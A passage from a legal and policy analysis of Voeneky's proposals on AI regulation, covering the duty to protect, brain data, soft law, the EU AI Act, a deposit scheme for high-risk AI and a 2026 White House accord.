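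No public authority has done anything to the buyer here, so human rights would not help the buyer if they only obliged states to refrain from harm. But states also have a duty to protect, which obliges them to take appropriate legal measures against harm by the manufacturer.

In 2020, Voeneky found EU law's protection of brain data inadequate. The General Data Protection Regulation has special categories for health data and biometric data, but she left open whether these cover everything worth protecting in brain data. A recording of how bored a player is, for instance, may reveal nothing about illness and may not identify anyone. The regulation also has exemptions from consent for scientific research, including research by private companies. She thought it highly questionable whether a company could use them for brain data.

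The EU's regulation on medical devices covers some products that have no medical purpose, including equipment that stimulates the brain with currents or magnetic fields. A headband that only records brain activity is not in that category. For certain high-risk devices, the regulation provides for a consultation before they go on the market, while a new drug needs a permit. Voeneky finds this difference unconvincing where the danger to health is the same. It is even less convincing for a consumer gadget, which has no medical benefit to weigh against the risk. The OECD adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology in December 2019, but as soft law it did not fill the gaps she saw in binding law.

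Voeneky's premises narrow the choice of a proportionate rule, though she doesn't draft one. A ban on collecting brain data would protect privacy but stop research on epilepsy and paralysis, and milder means are available. Doing nothing would breach the duty to protect. Between these extremes, a legislature could require explicit consent before a company reuses its customers' recordings for research, and a permit before it sells a device that stimulates the brain. Proportionality rules out the worst options and leaves lawmakers to choose among the rest, much as ethical advice does in her account of parliament.

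### How far the duty to protect reaches

In comments on a UN draft in October 2017, the United States did not accept that the covenant's right to life obliges states to protect people against private actors. Voeneky reports this in a footnote. She replies by citing the covenant's text, which requires the law to protect the right to life, along with a UN resolution and decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. The text is the best of these, because a law that did not cover private killers would do little to protect life. The European decisions do not bind the United States. Several of the leading AI companies are based there, so the government best placed to regulate them rejects the obligation she relies on.

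States that accept the duty have wide discretion in how they fulfil it. Voeneky requires only that their measures not be ineffective. A warning deep in the headband's manual would probably not meet this standard, but many weak rules would.

She also extends the duty to unlikely catastrophes. In 2015 she considered the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious damage. But it binds states only under particular environmental treaties, so she looked for a similar duty in human rights. She argues that the worse the possible harm, the less probable it needs to be before the state must act. At a minimum, the state must investigate. For AI, this covers scenarios in which a system rapidly improves itself beyond human ability.

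Her main German precedent is a 2010 Constitutional Court decision. A woman feared that experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, would create black holes and destroy the Earth, and complained that Germany was failing to protect her life. The court dismissed the complaint as inadmissible. But on Voeneky's reading, it also held that the government had needed to assess the risk and that the existing assessment was enough. This supports a duty to investigate under the German constitution, but not under international law. She also cites a 2015 UN draft on the right to life, which mentions long-term measures against general dangers such as industrial accidents. Applying the draft to a superintelligent machine would extend it well beyond such familiar hazards.

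Voeneky acknowledges that this extension is controversial. Some object that human rights developed to protect identifiable victims from cruel acts, and that extending them to remote risks overloads them. She replies that, given the purpose of human rights, a state that must protect one person from being killed can hardly ignore a risk to thousands. Glenn Cohen gives her some support in the Harvard volume, where he doubts that a right to health should favour identified people over statistical ones. But Voeneky and Neuman themselves warn against broadening human rights so far that they become unworkable.

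Another objection is that human rights protect individuals and not humanity. Voeneky replies that humanity consists of individuals. She does not claim rights for future generations, but she argues that states should look about 70 years ahead because, by her count, a child born today can expect to live more than 70 years in 157 countries. Seventy years from her 2017 lecture is 2087, which is later than 2040 and 2075, the dates she took from a survey of experts on when machines would overtake humans.

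The horizon moves forward with every new birth, so it extends further than it first appears to. It still excludes a harm that builds up slowly and arrives in 150 years, and under it, extinction counts only as the death of people now alive. Cohen would go further, because he finds it implausible that a right to health should exclude children who do not exist yet but certainly will.

Sartor's theory of rights also raises a practical difficulty. He holds that a person has a right if that person's interest is reason enough to impose a duty on someone else. Everyone's interest in staying alive could justify a duty to investigate catastrophic risks. But Sartor doubts that general duties to make AI robust create individual rights, since a developer can breach them without harming anyone in particular. Similarly, if a government skips a risk assessment and no harm results, it may have failed in its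 duty, but no citizen may be able to take it to court.

### Why she opposes a new digital right

In 2019 the Data Ethics Commission, a body advising the German government, argued for a right to digital self-determination. Voeneky sees no need for this right, or for a new Magna Carta for the digital age. Her main fear is that companies, as well as people, could claim the new right and use it against the people it was supposed to protect. She thinks the danger would be greater if the right included a right to use and exploit. For example, a headband manufacturer might invoke its digital self-determination to keep analysing its customers' recordings.

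That is a reason to draft the right carefully, and perhaps to reserve it for natural persons, but it doesn't show that every new digital right would do damage. Companies can already invoke some human rights, such as the protection of property under the European Convention on Human Rights, so relying only on existing rights does not remove the problem.

Her wider approach offers a better argument against creating new rights. The rights to privacy and protection from discrimination already bind states, whereas states would first have to agree to a new right. Meanwhile, a government could treat the negotiations as a sign that existing rights don't cover AI. Voeneky instead proposes a non-binding UN or UNESCO declaration that spells out what existing rights require for things like brain data.

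## Whether non-binding principles lead to adequate binding rules

Voeneky proposes a non-binding declaration with the working title "AI Ethics and Human Rights", modelled on the declaration on bioethics and human rights that UNESCO adopted in October 2005. This seems odd from someone who faults the OECD principles for soft wording and for omitting liability. Whether it makes sense depends on what the declaration would contain, and on whether such soft law promotes binding law or replaces it.

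### What the declaration would contain

Voeneky proposes that states identify the areas of AI research, development and use that seriously endanger core human rights. The declaration would set rules for each area, based on rights already in treaties and customary law. It could also include principles from AI ethics, such as fairness and explainability, as long as they have a meaningful core and make a human right more specific.

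Her paper contains some candidates for these rules, though she doesn't draft any. Where human rights or dignity are seriously at risk, she wants state regulation to keep a person in charge, so that a judge, not an AI system, decides a defendant's fate. She also suggests that an AI system should be at least as good as the human expert who normally does the task, so diagnostic software would have to match a doctor. She treats this as a minimum standard, whereas Germany's Data Ethics Commission saw an ethical duty to use a system that outperforms people, unless it does disproportionate harm in other ways.

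The proposal is consistent with her critique because her objections to the OECD text concern its authors and its content, and a declaration could avoid both problems without becoming a treaty. The duties behind the declaration would also already exist. A government that ignored its rule on brain data would still be bound by the right to privacy, and a court could use the rule to decide what that right requires. In *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a handbook that Voeneky co-edited, the international lawyer Thomas Burri (2022) agrees that soft law can help to interpret ambiguous binding law, though he is otherwise less hopeful about international law.

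The same mechanism could work against her. Governments that dislike the consequences of a right would help write the declaration, and they might agree to read the right narrowly, for instance as a right to privacy that covers only brain recordings that identify a person. A court that relied on this reading would give the buyer of a brain-sensing headband less protection than it could have without a declaration.

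### What UNESCO adopted in 2021

On 23 November 2021, UNESCO's member states adopted a text close to the one Voeneky wanted. Their Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is international soft law in her sense, and it improves on the OECD principles in several ways. Much of it consists of recommendations to governments on areas such as health, education and labour. It also includes a version of the proportionality test for the use of AI. Under the Recommendation, AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, and liability should always lie with the people and organisations behind a system.

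It offers less on Voeneky's own example, AI-driven neurotechnology. It provides that governments should consider the ethical questions this technology raises for dignity and autonomy, which is more a reminder than a rule. UNESCO's members adopted a separate recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025.

Nearly every state belonged to UNESCO in 2021, so the word "universal" fits this text better than it fits the OECD's. The main exception was the United States, which had left. It rejoined in 2023 and announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

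Pasqua points out in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, a post from the winter of 2025–26, that member states must also report periodically on what they have done. UNESCO's constitution requires these reports for recommendations but not for declarations, so the recommendation is slightly firmer than the declaration Voeneky asked for. But a government that files an empty report faces no penalty.

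### From guidelines to statutes

Marco Pasqua, a lawyer, calls soft law a "living laboratory" in which governments can try out ideas before turning them into law. His main example is the EU, where an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines in April 2019. The guidelines set seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, privacy, transparency and non-discrimination. The Commission proposed the AI Act two years later, and Pasqua traces the Act's rules on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights to the guidelines.

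Burri compared the Commission's draft with a wider set of ethical texts and found similar links. Under the draft, providers (companies that put high-risk AI systems on the market) had to examine their data for bias, give users enough information to interpret a system's output, and make the system accurate and secure. Engineers, campaigners and companies had already called for most of this in their own principles. But none of the ethical texts included a comprehensive risk management system, which became a central duty in the draft. The OECD principles of May 2019 did include systematic risk management, so international soft law may have contributed to this part of the draft.

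Pasqua's other example is the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Woll (2025), in *Das Rahmenübereinkommen des Europarats über KI und Menschenrechte, Demokratie und Rechtsstaatlichkeit*, describes how its AI convention came about. A conference in Helsinki in February 2019 led to a committee that examined whether a legal framework was necessary. It delivered a feasibility study in 2020 and a list of possible elements in 2021. A successor committee negotiated the treaty, which the Council's ministers adopted in May 2024.

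Neither example shows that soft law becomes binding by itself. Experts wrote the EU guidelines and no states agreed on them, so the guidelines are not international soft law by Voeneky's definition. The Council of Europe's committee was considering a legal framework from the start, which makes its reports preparatory work for a treaty. Woll's article has better evidence in an older case, where the Council of Europe adopted non-binding resolutions on personal data in the 1970s and then a binding convention in 1981.

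In other cases, non-binding principles have not led to binding rules. Pasqua notes that India and Australia still rely on voluntary frameworks and have no general AI statute. The OECD's policy observatory listed more than 900 national AI policies and initiatives in 2025, but many of these are strategies that bind no company. The 2019 principles on autonomous weapons have not led to a treaty. The EU differs because the body that commissioned the guidelines also had the power to propose a law and wanted one. This fits Voeneky's view that political will decides whether binding rules follow.

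### Where the two instruments stand

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in many cases until December 2027.

The Council of Europe's convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024. When Woll wrote, the EU and 14 states had signed it, among them the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. It enters into force once five signatories, including three Council members, have ratified it. According to Woll, the treaty relies on cooperation and political accountability and has no binding sanctions. Each state may apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or address the risks those companies create by other suitable measures. Voeneky wants states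 to spell out their duty to protect people from private actors, so for her this choice is the weakest part of the text.

No comparable global treaty exists. LBI-GMR's *Roundtable „AI Governance in a Fragmented Landscape“*, which announces an expert meeting in Munich in May 2026, mentions a 2024 draft UN convention on AI, data and human rights. The organisers were still looking for ways to advance negotiations on it.

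### Burri's objection

Burri draws a less comfortable lesson from the history of the AI Act. Companies, engineers and campaign groups wrote vague ethical norms, and lawmakers put them into domestic law before states had agreed on anything internationally. The Commission had a draft statute while UNESCO was still discussing its principles. Burri calls this process "norm diffusion" and describes international law as a bystander to it. He expected that by the time states negotiated a treaty, their legislatures would have settled on their own rules, and the treaty could only restate a consensus that others had reached.

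The Council of Europe's convention shows that a treaty was possible after all, but it is general and leaves states a good deal of choice, roughly as Burri would have predicted.

Burri's argument creates a difficulty for Voeneky. Her definition of soft law excludes the codes of private companies, but on his account these codes end up in legislation anyway. In her theory, a parliament's vote can make up for doubtful authorship, since elected representatives have then weighed the matter themselves. But the vote can't make up for vagueness. If a statute requires "appropriate" measures without specifying them, someone other than parliament has to decide what is appropriate.

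### Who decides which risks are acceptable?

Burri pointed out that the draft AI Act required providers to reduce risks until they could be "judged acceptable", and let the providers make that judgement. In all but a few cases, providers would also assess for themselves whether their systems complied with the regulation. He asked whether a court would reject the victims' claims if an enormously beneficial system caused grave harm after its provider had judged the risk acceptable.

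The final Act keeps the wording about acceptable risk, and providers still check their own compliance for most of the high-risk uses it lists. Lawmakers did add a right to an explanation for people affected by certain decisions, and they also required public bodies and some companies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

In *Neue Wege zur adaptiven Regulierung von Hochrisiko-KI-Technologien* (2021), the mathematician Thorsten Schmidt and Voeneky objected to the draft on similar grounds. They noted that high-risk AI would need no permit, unlike a new drug or vaccine. The Commission had already argued that strong enforcement after market entry was the better solution, because AI was developing fast and expertise in auditing it was only just building up. Schmidt and Voeneky doubted this, because the draft had no rules on liability and set only upper limits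 for fines. They were also struck that authorities could waive the compliance check to protect key industrial assets.

The EU has since filled part of the gap on liability. Its 2024 directive on defective products covers software, including AI, but a victim still has to find a company that can pay damages. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

### A deposit before market entry

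Schmidt and Voeneky's proposal starts from that last problem. They think the usual approaches, regulation and liability, have both failed too often. Regulators approved Boeing's 737 MAX and diesel cars with manipulated emissions. Liability works only after the damage, and a company can limit what it pays through a settlement or bankruptcy, as happened in the American opioid cases. They would therefore add to the existing rules a requirement that a company pay a sum into a fund as security before it sells a high-risk AI product.

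The law would define which products might be high-risk. A commission of independent experts would examine each one, describe possible accidents with their costs and probabilities, and set the deposit, taking the company's finances into account. The company would also need a test procedure that met the commission's benchmark. Once the product was in use, the company would collect data on its performance, and the commission would review the deposit regularly, perhaps every year. If the product caused damage, the company's deposit would pay for it first and the company would owe the rest. After five to ten years without damage, the company would get its deposit back. The scheme is "adaptive" because the commission can adjust the deposit to new evidence within a framework set by parliament.

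The economic reason for a deposit is that a company can't lose more than it owns. For example, a hypothetical company with assets of 100 million euros can sell a cautious or a risky version of its diagnostic software, each with a 2 per cent chance of a disastrous failure.

| Invented figures, in millions of euros over five years | Cautious version | Risky version |
|---|---|---|
| Profit if nothing goes wrong | 10 | 20 |
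| Harm to patients if the software fails | 150 | 1,000 |
| Company's expected gain without a guarantee | 7.8 | 17.6 |
| Expected harm that the company couldn't pay for | 1 | 18 |
| Company's expected gain if it paid that amount in advance | 6.8 | −0.4 |

Either failure would bankrupt the company, so it loses 100 million in both cases. The risky version is therefore more attractive to it, and would remain so if the harm were ten times greater. If the company had to pay in advance for the harm it couldn't cover, the charge would be the unpaid damage multiplied by its probability. For the risky version this is 2 per cent of 900 million, or 18 million. The cautious version would then be better for the company as well as for patients.

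But the deposit costs the company much less than the table suggests, because the scheme pays it back. If the company could otherwise earn 5 per cent a year, locking up 18 million for five years would cost it about 5 million, and the risky version would still be more profitable. In this example, a deposit of roughly 35 million would change the company's decision. The fund would then hold 35 million against 900 million of unpaid harm.

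A deposit large enough to compensate every patient can instead keep a useful product off the market. For the cautious version, the deposit would be 50 million, and tying up that much money would cost the company more than it expects to earn. The deposit needed to give a company the right incentive can be very different from the one needed to compensate all victims. Schmidt and Voeneky want the scheme to do both, but for rare disasters it probably can't without public money or contributions from other companies. They reject joint liability because makers of safe products should not pay for makers of dangerous ones.

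They also considered compulsory insurance but rejected it, partly because insurers have too little data on new products. The commission would also lack this data. When its members disagree, Schmidt and Voeneky suggest giving more weight to those whose past estimates were more accurate. If one expert proposes 10 million and another, whose estimates have had three times the variance, proposes 40 million, the first gets three times the weight and the deposit is 17.5 million. This works for failures that happen often enough for experts to build up a record, but not for a kind of accident that has never occurred.

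The scheme also leaves the company in charge of the data that determine whether it gets its money back. That is better than having no data, but it resembles the self-assessment they criticised in the AI Act. The commission would need its own access to, for instance, hospitals' records and patients' complaints.

Schmidt and Voeneky expect the objection that their commission would mean rule by experts. They answer that an act of parliament should fix how the commission is appointed, which disciplines its members come from and how it reaches decisions. Voeneky defended the same model for dangerous virus research, and in both cases it leaves the commission to decide how cautious to be. Schmidt and Voeneky say that societies may reasonably accept different risks, and that one with an ageing population and poor public transport might want automated cars sooner. They cite a ruling on nuclear energy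 in which Germany's Constitutional Court allowed lawmakers to reassess a technology because public attitudes had changed, even without new facts. If acceptable risk is political to that extent, parliament should also set the commission's level of caution.

The deposit scheme cannot work for superhuman AI, at least as a means of compensation, because no deposit can compensate for the death of humanity. Schmidt and Voeneky concede that the possible losses exceed any scale, as do the possible gains that tempt a company to build such AI. The scheme is more promising for ordinary high-risk products, and they offer it as a model for national law, a treaty or a soft-law declaration.

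### The White House Accord

The newest test of voluntary rules for AI is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 (Arnold & Porter 2026, *What's In A Name?*). Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

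This report applies Voeneky's criteria to the accord, but the conclusions are not hers. The accord falls outside her definition of international soft law because its parties are companies and a single government. It therefore lacks even the limited legitimacy that comes from agreement among states, although people in every country use these companies' products.

Her main concern about procedure would be independence. Under the accord, the companies agreed to rules for themselves and will hire the auditors who check on them. An auditor who depends on a company for future contracts has a reason to be lenient. For advisory bodies, she recommends disclosure of financial links and a single long term, and both remedies would be useful here too.

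The accord does better than the OECD principles on accountability, since an outsider will examine what a company reports. But the auditors are, awkwardly, due before the minimum standards. Safety teams, audits and internal controls are also all procedures. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its procedure for releasing a model and still have no basis for objecting to the harm the model does.

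The larger question under her theory is whether the government has met its duty to protect people from private companies, a duty the United States disputes. A voluntary pact could be a reasonable first step while lawmakers prepare a statute. On its own, it is probably not enough for the most serious risks, because a company that dismissed its auditor would be breaking a promise to the president but not the law.
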